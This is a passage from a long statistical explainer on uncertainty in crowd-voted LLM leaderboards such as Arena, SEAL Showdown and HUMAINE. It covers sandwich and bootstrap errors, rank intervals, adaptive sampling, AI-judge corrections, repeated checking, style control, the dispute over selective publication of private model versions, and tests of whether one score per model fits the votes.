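All these intervals assume that errors in the scores are roughly normal and centred on zero. Whether that holds also depends on the network of comparisons. Han and colleagues examine a design in which two reference systems each meet every other system equally often but never meet each other. As more systems are added, the random error in the estimated gap between the two reference systems shrinks. Their limit on the bias in that estimate doesn't shrink with the random error, because it depends mainly on the number of votes per pair. With many systems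 and few votes per pair, the interval could therefore be narrow and off-centre.

### Three routes to a standard error

The error in a fitted score is roughly the random part of the log-likelihood's slope divided by its curvature. For many systems at once, this gives

variance of the scores ≈ J⁻¹ V J⁻¹

where J is the information matrix and V is the variance of the slopes.

**Inverse information.** If the choice model is correct and votes are independent, V equals J and the formula reduces to J⁻¹. This is the quickest method, and the figures above were computed with it.

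The **sandwich standard error** keeps the whole formula and estimates V from the votes, by averaging the squared difference between each result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and its predicted probability. It therefore doesn't require the model to be correct. Suppose the scores predict a 90% win rate for a pair whose true rate is 80%. The squared differences then average 0.17 instead of the 0.09 the model implies, and the sandwich formula includes the excess.

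When there are no ties, the correction has almost no effect for closely matched systems. If the predicted win rate is 50%, the squared difference is 0.25 whichever system wins, so it can't be used to detect a misfit. But if an analyst counts a tie as half a win for each side, every tie between equal systems has a difference of zero. About 36% of battles in the 2023–24 Arena log had no winner, which would make the sandwich standard error for close pairs about 20% smaller than the one from inverse information.

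**Bootstrap.** The analyst draws a new set of votes at random from the recorded ones, with replacement, and fits the scores again. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of a system's fitted scores gives its interval. The bootstrap needs no formula for the variance and, like the sandwich, doesn't require a correct model. It can fail for systems that win or lose almost every vote. For example, a system that has lost only three votes has about a 5% chance of losing none in a resampled set, which makes its score infinite.

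In their usual form all three routes also assume that votes are independent.

### Why score intervals don't give rank intervals

Ranks can't be read straight from the score intervals, because intervals that don't overlap don't necessarily settle the order of two systems. Suppose A scores 1531, B 1508 and C 1480, with 800 decisive votes between each pair. The standard error of the gap between any two scores is about 10 points.

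If the leaderboard fixes the average of the three scores, each score has a margin of ±11 points. A's interval runs from 1520 to 1542, B's from 1497 to 1519 and C's from 1469 to 1491, so no two overlap. If the leaderboard fixes C at 1480, the margins for A and B become ±20. A's interval then runs from 1511 to 1551 and B's from 1488 to 1528, so they overlap by 17 points. The votes and the gaps between scores are the same in both cases, so the overlap comes only from the arbitrary choice of zero point.

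Intervals for score gaps don't have this problem, but checking many gaps raises the chance of finding a false difference. If A, B and C were equally good, at least one of three ordinary 95% intervals would exclude zero about 12% of the time. The remedy is to widen all the intervals until, in 95% of repetitions, every one contains its true gap. For three equally well-measured systems, this means multiplying the standard error by 2.34 instead of 1.96.

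| Pair | Gap | Ordinary 95% interval | Simultaneous 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 23 | 3.3 to 42.7 | −0.5 to 46.5 |
| B and C | 28 | 8.3 to 47.7 | 4.5 to 51.5 |
| A and C | 51 | 31.3 to 70.7 | 27.5 to 74.5 |

The simultaneous intervals show that A and B are both better than C, but not which of A and B is better. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems shown to be better than it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number shown to be worse than it. So A and B could each be first or second, and C is third. Whenever all the gap intervals contain the true gaps, all the rank intervals contain the true ranks, so the 95% guarantee also applies to the rank intervals.

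*Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) developed this approach for places and countries, deriving rank intervals from simultaneous intervals for score gaps. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) does the same with data from comparisons. To find the multiplier for the standard errors, a computer can simulate errors for all the scores together many times, record the largest standardised error among the gaps in each simulation, and take the value that 95% of these largest errors fall below. Fang and colleagues describe a related method, the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, as effective for ranks.

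*Lagrangian Inference for Ranking Problems* (2021) instead tests whether the true ranking has a chosen property, such as a particular system being in the top ten. Fang and colleagues note that its proof requires at least (n log n)² votes for every pair compared, where n is the number of systems. For 427 systems, that is 6.7 million votes per pair. Such conditions describe how the number of votes must grow with the number of systems and aren't exact minimums, but they show that a proof can assume far more votes than a leaderboard has. Other proofs that Fang and colleagues review need far fewer.

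Rank intervals widen as the list grows. Mogstad and colleagues found narrow intervals when they ranked the 50 most populous US commuting zones by social mobility, but the rankings were much less informative when they included every zone. For Arena's 427 systems, a simple correction that divides the 5% error equally among all 90,951 pairs requires a gap of about five standard errors to rank one system above another. Establishing a 2-point gap by that standard would take about 757,000 direct votes. Requiring only that two systems' intervals not overlap would be far too lax. If all 427 systems were equally good and equally well measured, that rule would produce about 500 false orderings.

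A reader who cares about one system chosen in advance needs a guarantee for that system's rank alone. This involves fewer gaps (426), so the same correction requires only 3.9 standard errors. The software described in *csranks* (2024) computes both kinds of interval, as well as a set of systems that could be among the best few.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-placed system on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have held any rank from 1 to 29. The top five systems had an average of 27 possible ranks each. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes showing such uncertainty in a diagram that draws lines only between systems whose order is established. For the three systems above,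 lines would run from A to C and from B to C, but not between A and B.

### When earlier votes decide which pairs people see

The standard theory treats the set of comparisons as fixed, but leaderboards often choose the next pair based on earlier votes. This makes sense because close pairs need the most votes and visitors prefer good answers, but it can bias the scores. If a site shows a new system less often after a few unlucky losses, its score has little chance to recover, while a system that wins early by luck gets more votes, which average the luck out.

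Sargent and colleagues tested the effect in 1,000 trials, each with 10,000 simulated battles among ten language models. A scoring program replaced the human voters. The researchers computed 90% intervals for all 45 score gaps and recorded the lowest coverage among them.

| How the site chose pairs | Ordinary fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Mostly close pairs | 50% | 87% |
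| Rule from Chiang and colleagues' Chatbot Arena paper | 88% | 88% |
| Higher chance for the top 30%, based on Arena's 2025 description | 72% | 88% |

The weighted fit counts each vote in inverse proportion to the chance that the site would show that pair. A battle with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as one with a 10% chance, which corrects for the site showing some pairs more often than others. The Chatbot Arena paper's rule for choosing pairs did little harm even without weights because it spread votes almost evenly.

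Weighting requires that every pair keep some minimum chance of appearing, that the rule for choosing pairs stabilize over time, and that the analyst know each pair's chance. Rare pairs with large weights also add noise. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), an analysis of the public Arena log, notes that the rule in force when people cast their votes is unpublished, so outside researchers can't compute exact weights for that log.

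### Adding an AI judge's predictions

Human votes are scarce, but an AI judge can compare answers to thousands more prompts at little cost. Prediction-powered methods use these judgements and correct them with the human votes. Suppose a judge predicts that model A would win 60% of battles on 30,000 prompts that have no human votes. On another 1,000 prompts that do have human votes, the judge predicts 62%, but people choose A 57% of the time. The judge overrates A by five percentage points on these prompts, so the corrected estimate is 55%.

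The gain depends on how closely the judge agrees with people. If A and B are evenly matched, the judge agrees with people in 80% of battles, and judge-only prompts are plentiful, the best combination of human votes and judge predictions gives a margin of error 20% smaller than human votes alone. If the judge agrees only half the time, its predictions add nothing, and the method gives them almost no weight.

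*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to build rank intervals from win rates, assuming the site picks pairs uniformly at random. Sargent and colleagues extended it to sites that adapt their choice of pairs. In their simulations, the judge's predictions narrowed score intervals by 19% and rank intervals by 10%. In a separate test, the method correctly established which system was best in 38% of trials when the site picked pairs evenly, 52% when it concentrated on candidates for first place, and 74% when it also used the judge.

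Intervals based on the judge alone had 0% coverage for the worst-covered gap, so the human correction is essential. Sargent and colleagues also proved that replacing human votes on a pair with an imperfect judge's votes reduces precision. Their "human" votes came from a scoring program, so the size of the gain with real voters is uncertain.

### When people check the ranking repeatedly

A 95% interval has its stated coverage if the analyst computes it once, at a time fixed in advance. Public leaderboards update constantly, and each look at the updated results is another chance for a false result to appear. People are also most likely to announce a result when it looks decisive.

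Khosravi and Huo (2026) measured the effect of repeated checking in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, using six equally good simulated models answering 2,000 test questions. Standard rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong in 3% to 4% of runs when the researchers checked the results once. When they checked 200 times, the intervals were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used. A method designed for continuous checking was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

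These methods, called anytime-valid, measure evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with one unit and bets a tenth of their current wealth on A in every vote between A and B, so their wealth rises by 10% when A wins and falls by 10% when B wins. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 5%. An analyst who declares A better when the gambler reaches 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of doing so when A is no better, however often they check.

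This protection requires more votes. If A's true win rate is 55%, the gambler typically needs about 600 votes to reach 20 units, while an ordinary interval computed once would exclude 50% after about 380. The guarantee also assumes that earlier votes don't help predict the next one, so it can fail if one person keeps voting for the same system.

Khosravi and Huo's method needs a fixed list of models that all answer the same test questions. For battles, *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* uses the same kind of evidence and lets the site adapt its choice of pairs. As Khosravi and Huo describe it, this second method divides the permitted error equally among all ordered pairs. With 427 models, the gambler would have to reach 3.6 million units instead of 20, which takes about 3,000 votes at a 55% win rate.

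*Certified Corruption Budgets* applied such a standard to the Arena log, where 3,926 pairs of systems had met. It could certify a result for 613 of those pairs (16%) with a guarantee that covered every pair. GPT-4o's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 5,868 battles, passed when the analysis considered that pair alone but failed under the guarantee for all pairs.

Sargent and colleagues' intervals, by contrast, are valid only at a single time chosen in advance. A leaderboard that used them would need a separate safeguard against repeated checking.

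### What the interval covers when the model is wrong

When the model is misspecified, no set of scores reproduces the true win rates, but the estimates still approach the best-fitting scores as votes accumulate. At these scores, each system's predicted wins match its true wins over the mix of pairs and prompts that people see. A sandwich or bootstrap interval can cover these scores at its stated rate.

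The best-fitting scores depend on how often the site shows each pair of models. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. If people see all three pairs equally often, the three scores are equal. If the site almost never shows A against C, A scores about 70 points above B, and B about 70 points above C. If it almost never shows A against B, B comes first and A last. More votes with the same mix of pairs would narrow the confidence intervals, but the scores would still depend on that mix.

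Sargent and colleagues deal with this by defining the target in advance as the scores that fit best when every pair counts equally and the prompts come from a fixed population. Their weights keep the target the same even if the site changes how it picks pairs. An organiser who cared mainly about the leading systems could reasonably weight the pairs differently. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) instead lets the ranking vary with the prompt.

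One of Sargent and colleagues' simulations shows that a best-fitting score can differ greatly from what a reader might mean by quality. Four systems have strengths that vary with the prompt, and the first varies much more than the others. On an average prompt, the first system is 174 points stronger than the second, and by the simulation's formula it would win about 56% of their direct battles. But the second system beats the two weaker ones more reliably, and its best-fitting score is about 16 points higher than the first system's. With enough votes, a valid 95% interval for the difference between their scores would therefore exclude zero and place the second system ahead. Whether that ranking is right depends on what "better" means. The simulation has no single true quality for each system, so the interval's coverage of true quality is undefined.

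## How public leaderboards collect votes and report uncertainty

Arena started as a project of the research organisation LMSYS and later became a company, which for a time was called LMArena. It has also changed its method, and some of the changes alter what a score or a margin of error means.

### From running Elo scores to Bradley–Terry

The early leaderboard used Elo scores, which change after every vote. A system gains K × (result − predicted result) points, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant the organisers choose. If K is 4, a system gains 2 points for beating an equally rated opponent.

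Scores like this keep fluctuating however many votes they include. With K at 4 and opponents of known strength, the score of a system of constant quality would vary around its true value with a standard deviation of about 19 points. That is as large as the gap between first and fourth place on Arena's list in mid-November 2026. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this both a benefit and a drawback. A running score adapts when the pattern of votes changes, but only a score fitted to all the votes at once converges on a fixed value. By the time of their 2024 paper, Chiang and colleagues had switched to Bradley–Terry scores because these are better suited to statistical estimation.

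### Which pairs people see and how much each vote counts

The 2024 paper also proposed a rule for choosing pairs. The site shows a pair with a probability proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and v is their variance. This is roughly the amount by which one more vote would shrink the margin of error for the pair's win rate. The amount falls steeply as votes accumulate, so a pair with 100 votes comes up about eight times as often as an equally close pair with 400.

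In a simulation based on real votes, estimating win rates to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random pairs and 4,400 with the adaptive rule. Estimating scores took 17,200 votes with random pairs and 16,400 with the adaptive rule. The rule helps much less with scores, probably because each score already uses votes from many pairs.

Chiang and colleagues weighted the votes to correct for this unequal sampling, so that every pair counted equally. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a revised weighting scheme in July 2025, and Arena acknowledged that the new scheme widened the intervals.

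Chiang and colleagues compared sandwich and bootstrap intervals in a simulation and chose the sandwich, which gave narrower intervals when there were many votes. According to the changelog, however, Arena's leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025. Arena then switched to a direct, sandwich-type formula after finding that the two methods gave nearly the same intervals.

LMArena has published its ranking calculation as Arena-Rank, an open-source Python package that runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code. Anyone can run it on the votes LMArena has released, such as a set of about 140,000. These are only a fraction of all the votes, so outsiders can check the calculation but can't reproduce the current leaderboard.

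### What goes into the count

Since July 2025, Arena has kept only a limited number of battles for each of the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which the visitor tries to find out which model is answering (less than 4%) and filters out voters with anomalous voting patterns.

In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from sessions that start as a chat with a single model. It interrupts 10% of these sessions and turns them into battles between two random models. These conversations are longer and involve harder questions and more coding, and Arena counts only the decisive votes. Arena found that voters in this setting favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so it added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. The extra votes narrow the intervals, but they also change the mix of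 prompts and therefore the best-fitting scores that the intervals are meant to cover.

### How far the votes agree with careful judges

Chiang and colleagues drew samples of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, and had two Berkeley graduate students judge them, spending three to five minutes on each battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. This is weaker evidence for the quality of the votes than it looks, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of these battles, so two judges would often agree even if their choices had nothing to do with the particular answers.

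When GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13b, the first student agreed with the original voters 73% of the time. Leaving ties aside, they would have agreed 75% of the time by chance if each had picked at random but chosen GPT-4-Turbo as often as they actually did (89% for the student and 81% for the voters). The second student agreed with the voters 78% of the time, compared with 73% by chance. The two students agreed with each other 90% of the time, compared with 79% by chance. The students' agreement with the voters exceeded chance by more when the opponent was GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 74% and 83%, compared with 67% and 71% by chance.

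The crowd and the students therefore agreed on which model was better, but the check doesn't show that single votes are reliable. It also didn't include closely matched models, whose order is most uncertain.

### Style control

LMSYS (2024) introduced style control to separate the substance of an answer from its presentation. The idea is to add the differences in style between the two answers to the difference in scores:

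log-odds that 1 beats 2 = s₁ − s₂ + γ₁ × (difference in length) + γ₂ × (difference in number of headers) + …

Other terms cover bold text and list items. The fit estimates the γs and the scores from the same votes. A style-controlled score predicts how a system would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, shows how much an answer's length, formatting and loading time can affect results. Answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than the other answer won only 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before Scale AI adjusted for all three factors and fourth afterward. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat moved from second to first.

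Whether the adjusted ranking is better depends on why people prefer long answers. The adjustment removes a bias if people like length for its own sake, but it also removes some real quality if longer answers tend to contain more of what people need. Scale AI found that people also preferred answers that took longer to load. It suggested that they might take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but said that something unmeasured could explain the pattern.

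The margins of error are calculated for a fixed list of style terms, so they don't include the uncertainty from choosing that list. In August 2025, Arena made the model without style adjustment the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena now gives each system a "raw rank", which is simply its position by score, and a rank spread. As Arena defines them, the ends of the spread are:

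- best rank = 1 + the number of systems whose whole interval lies above this one's
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other systems whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one's

In mid-November 2026, the leading system scored 1526 ± 10, which put the bottom of its interval at 1516. Only two other systems had intervals that reached above 1516, so its worst rank was 3.

Chiang and colleagues used a similar rule in 2024, but their intervals were wide enough to contain all the true scores at once in 95% of repetitions, so the 95% guarantee also applied to the ranks. Arena's rank spread instead uses each system's ordinary 95% interval. Even if all 427 intervals are valid, about 21 will miss the true score on average, so the rank spreads have no guaranteed coverage.

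The rule ranks one system above another only when their intervals do not overlap, so it is still often cautious for a single system chosen in advance. Suppose the best system has 20 rivals that are very slightly weaker, and all the systems have equally wide intervals and independent errors. The rule wrongly excludes the best system from first place about 4% of the time, or about 7% with 50 such rivals.

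Dividing the 5% error among all 427 scores would restore a guarantee for the whole list, but it would make every interval about twice as wide. The leader's rank spread in mid-November would then run from 1 to about 10 instead of 1 to 3. The runner-up had far more votes, and its spread would grow only from 1–3 to 1–4.

Arena also calls two systems tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is misleading. The leader's spread of 1–3 overlaps with the fourth system's spread of 3–10 because either could be third. But their score intervals don't overlap, so by Arena's own rule the fourth system can't rank above the leader.

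### Reading the table from November 2026

These were the top six systems in Arena's mid-November table. The last column gives an ordinary 95% interval for the gap, calculated as if the errors in the two scores were independent.

| System | Score | Votes | Rank spread | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 4 ± 11 |
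| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 15 ± 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 19 ± 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 22 ± 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 | 23 ± 10 |

The data in the table aren't enough to determine the order of the two Gemini models. A reader who had planned to compare only Carbon and Muse Wonder could conclude that Carbon's score was higher, even though the two models' rank spreads overlap. That conclusion would need a stricter test if the reader had noticed the gap only while scanning the list.

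How ties are counted also affects these figures. In what appears to be the same table with ties left out, the leader had 1550 ± 13 points from 3,309 votes, and its lead over fourth place was 24 points, compared with 19 when ties were included. Counting a tie as half a win for each side pulls the scores together and narrows the intervals.

Comparing later scores with earlier margins of error gives a rough check on those margins. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was second with 1505 ± 4, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese news site IT之家. By 22 November they had 1504 and 1503 points and ranked sixth and seventh, mainly because stronger models had joined the leaderboard. Eight of September's top ten were still in the top 15, and the November scores of all eight were within their September margins. The later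 scores include the earlier votes, which makes agreement more likely, but three of the eight had received more than three-quarters of their votes since September.

Sorting by raw score can put systems with few votes at the top, because their scores have the largest errors. For example, Arena published a smaller text table on 21 December 2025, based on 52,096 votes. A Baidu model ranked first with 1503 ± 47 points from 179 votes, and its rank spread ran from 1 to 38.

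### Picking the best of many private versions

A company can exploit the same noise by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Arena allowed this and that a few large companies had benefited. The researchers found 27 unreleased Meta models on the site in the month before Meta launched Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

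Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions inflates the reported score. Suppose a company tests N equally good versions and Arena measures each to within ±10 points (a standard error of 5.1), with independent, normally distributed errors. The highest score is then too high on average, and its interval contains the true score with a probability of about 0.975 to the power N, because none of the N errors may exceed the upper margin.

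| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score | Coverage of its "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 95% |
| 2 | 3 points | 95% |
| 5 | 6 points | 88% |
| 10 | 8 points | 78% |
| 27 | 10 points | 50% |
| 50 | 11 points | 28% |

The published margin would be ±10 in every row, since the formula for it doesn't include the number of versions.

If the versions' true scores differ, much of the gain is real. For example, if those scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest scorer among 27 versions would score about 22 points above the average version. About 18 of those points would reflect a real advantage with Arena's voters, and the rest would be luck.

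Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, but their paper reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary amount of variation. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table above.

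Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the two copies' intervals overlapped. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of about 20, but a company that publishes the higher score still benefits from the noise.

LMArena's better argument is that the bias fades as new visitors vote. If luck inflates a version's score by 10 points after 4,000 votes, 4,000 new votes reduce the inflation to 5 points, and 36,000 new votes reduce it to 1. The margin of error falls more slowly, from ±10 to ±7 and then ±3. The interval is therefore least reliable just after a launch, when the score is likely to attract the most attention.

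In an earlier reply, Arena pointed out that it published only the score of the version a company released. The programmer Simon Willison objected that companies could still use the scores to choose which version to release.

Arena has since changed how it labels scores more than it has changed its rules for testing. In September 2025 it began to label a model's score "preliminary" if people had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had first promised such a label only when a company tested more than ten models in parallel, but that promise set a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and the current policy gives no number. Under Arena's policy of April 2026, companies may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw the versions they don't want. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish how many versions a company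 tested, so readers can't correct a score for this selection.

### Unequal exposure and retired models

Singh and colleagues also found that visitors saw some companies' models far more often than others'. On some days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while no model from the smaller company Reka exceeded 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

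LMArena and the researchers reported similar shares of battles involving open models, which anyone can download. LMArena's figure was 40.9%, and the researchers' figures add up to 38.6%. LMArena accused the researchers of claiming only 8.8%, but that number covered only fully open-source models. The researchers reported another 29.7% for other downloadable models.

Weighting can correct the scores for unequal exposure, but companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. To test whether training on these prompts helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. The version trained without Arena data beat a comparison model on 23.5% of a set of difficult Arena prompts, while the version trained with 70% Arena data beat it on 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve. LMArena objected that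 an AI judge, not human voters, had chosen the winners. The experiment therefore shows that a company can tune a model to Arena's prompts, but it does not show how many leaderboard points this would earn.

A retired model's score mostly reflects the prompts people submitted while Arena was still showing it, and prompts change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Of the 243 public models in the study, Arena had almost stopped showing 205, though it officially listed only 47 as retired.

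Singh and colleagues simulated an extreme case with four models and two kinds of task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. When most battles shifted from the first task to the second, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four. The actual shift in prompts could have a much smaller effect, and it affects comparisons among current models less.

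Weighting can't keep scores unbiased for pairs that have zero probability of being sampled, such as a retired model and a later arrival, although Arena states in its policy that it does so whatever the sampling probabilities. Weighting also doesn't undo the selection of versions that scored well by luck. Singh and colleagues asked for five changes: no withdrawn scores, a limit on private versions, equal rates of removal for open and closed models, sampling that favours uncertain pairs, and a full list of removed models. The April 2026 policy clearly provides only the list of removed models.

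### Leaderboards that register or recruit their raters

Two newer leaderboards have more information about their voters. Scale AI runs SEAL Showdown for registered users of its chat application, and the research platform Prolific pays participants in the study behind its leaderboard, as described in *HUMAINE*.

| | Arena | SEAL Showdown | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Anyone, as often as they like | Verified users, one account each | Paid participants from 22 groups in the US and UK |
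| What they compare | Mostly two models that the site picks | The model they are already using and a challenger | Two models that an algorithm picks, over at least three turns |
| Model of choice | Bradley–Terry, with style terms | Bradley–Terry, with terms for style, loading time and the model already in use | Bradley–Terry with Davidson's ties and adjustments for each group |
| Intervals | Direct formula, one per system | Bootstrap, one per system | Bayesian, for all scores together |
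| Ranks | Raw rank and rank spread | 1 + number of clearly better systems | Average rank and probability of being best |

SEAL Showdown occasionally interrupts a conversation to offer the user a comparison, which they can decline before they see either answer. It first draws a pool of model pairs with the rule from Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper, then waits for a user who is already talking to one of the two models. Since people choose which model to talk to, the sample partly depends on users' habits. Scale AI adds a term to its statistical model of users' choices to account for any advantage of the AI model already in use.

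Users with fewer than 20 battles cast 95.3% of the votes, so repeated votes by one person should distort the intervals less than on Arena. But the registered users were not typical of the public, since 88.6% had a college degree and their median age was 31.

In the September 2025 launch table, GPT-5 Chat led with 1113 points (+9/−7), ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 with 1094 (+9/−7). Four models shared third place because Scale AI sets a model's rank by counting only the rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Like Arena's rank spread, this rule uses a separate interval for each model and doesn't guarantee that all the ranks are correct together.

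HUMAINE goes further by choosing its raters. Prolific aimed for about 1,000 participants in each of 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Within each group, an algorithm based on TrueSkill matched models of similar estimated strength. The first release had 21,352 sets of judgements on 27 models from more than 20,000 people, so most people contributed only one. The standard intervals assume independent votes, and this data comes much closer to that than Arena's log does. The leaderboard has since grown. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports 23,404 participants, paid £9 an hour, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports 174,000 votes on 33 models.

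Each participant named an overall winner and also judged four separate qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness. For each question, wins for A, ties and wins for B occur in the proportions e^η : ν : e^(−η), where

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a model's baseline score, and u is the sum of its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The fit shrinks these adjustments towards zero unless the votes show a consistent pattern, so a few unusual votes in a small group don't have a large effect. Prolific then weights the groups by their share of the population. If people over 55 cast a third of the votes but make up 40% of adults, their preferences count for 40%. This corrects for the characteristics Prolific measured, but not for other ways paid online participants might differ from the public.

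A Bayesian fit produces many complete sets of scores, each plausible given the votes and the prior assumptions. Prolific ranks the models within each set, so its rank intervals reflect the uncertainty in all the scores together. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in about 97% of the sets. This figure is a probability under the fitted model, not a coverage rate, and it depends on the model's assumptions, including that the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics simply add together. If an older Democrat's tastes differ from the sum of the age and politics adjustments, the model can't represent the difference, and the 97% doesn't account for that error.

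## Tests of whether one score per model fits the votes

Mosteller's test of fit compares observed win rates with those that the fitted scores predict. It found no sign in baseball results that Case V was wrong. Researchers have since tested Arena's votes several times, and their tests reject the one-score rule when there are enough votes. The departures from the rule are small, typically around two percentage points in a pair's win rate.

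### Chains and cycles

Under the one-score rule, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C 69% of the time. The log-odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A are then about 0.4, 0.4 and −0.8, which sum to zero. If A beat C only 60% of the time, the log-odds would sum to 0.4, and no three scores could reproduce all three win rates.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that, for any number of systems, a set of scores can reproduce every win rate if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs. The number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs, minus the number of systems, plus one. Three systems that have all been compared with each other form one cycle. Five systems compared only along a single chain form none, so scores can reproduce any win rates along the chain and the fit can't be tested.

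### Circles of majorities and milder failures

A failure of the one-score rule doesn't have to be a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three weaker conditions that may survive when the rule fails. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, they work out as follows:

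| How often A beats C | What the three win rates satisfy |
|---|---|
| 77.8% | The one-score rule, in its Bradley–Terry form |
| Any other rate of 70% or more | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 60% to 70% | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| 50% to 60% | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| Below 50% | None of these: the majorities form a circle |

In every row but the last, the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, so a ranking still exists even though the odds are wrong.

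True circles in majority preferences can arise even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if voters' orders are completely random, the chance of a circle among three options stays above a fixed positive level however many people vote. With such voters and many options, a circle somewhere is almost certain. Most chatbot voters prefer a strong system to a weak one, so their orders are far from random, and circles are most likely among systems of nearly equal quality.

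*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined seven small tables of win rates from Arena and another source, covering text, images, video and search. In all seven, one model beat every other model more than half the time, but strong transitivity failed. Weak transitivity failed in four, including a table of image generators in which B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52% of the time, and C beat B 51% of the time.

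These are raw win rates with no allowance for noise. If three systems are exactly equal, the recorded majorities still form a circle one time in four, and it takes about 2,400 votes on a pair to distinguish a 52% win rate from 50%. The image example is therefore better evidence of a near-tie than of a circle.

### Makur and Singh's test

Makur and Singh built a test that allows for noise in the votes. Their null hypothesis is that one score per model, combined with a curve chosen in advance (normal for Case V, logistic for Bradley–Terry), can give the true win probability of every compared pair. They fit the scores to half of the votes on each pair and compare the predictions with the other half. Scores fitted to a set of votes also fit some of its noise, so testing them on the same votes would make the agreement look too good.

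The obvious measure of misfit is the squared difference between the observed and predicted win rates, but it is too large on average. With 100 votes on an evenly matched pair, chance alone gives an average squared difference of 0.0025, as much as a real gap of five percentage points. Makur and Singh correct for this. If one system wins Z of the k votes in the second half and the scores predict a win rate of F, the pair contributes

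Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) − 2F × Z/k + F²

The average of this expression is the squared gap between the true win rate and F. The test statistic sums the expression over all pairs. If the scores are right, the total should be close to zero. A large total is evidence against the Thurstonian model.

When every pair of n systems has k votes, the smallest typical departure from the one-score model that any test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). A departure of size ε in every pair adds about n²ε² to the total across pairs, while chance errors partly cancel and add about n/k. The two are equal when ε is 1/√(nk). For 21 systems and 200 votes per pair, 1/√(nk) is about 1.5 percentage points, but the exact limit also depends on a constant that the theory doesn't specify.

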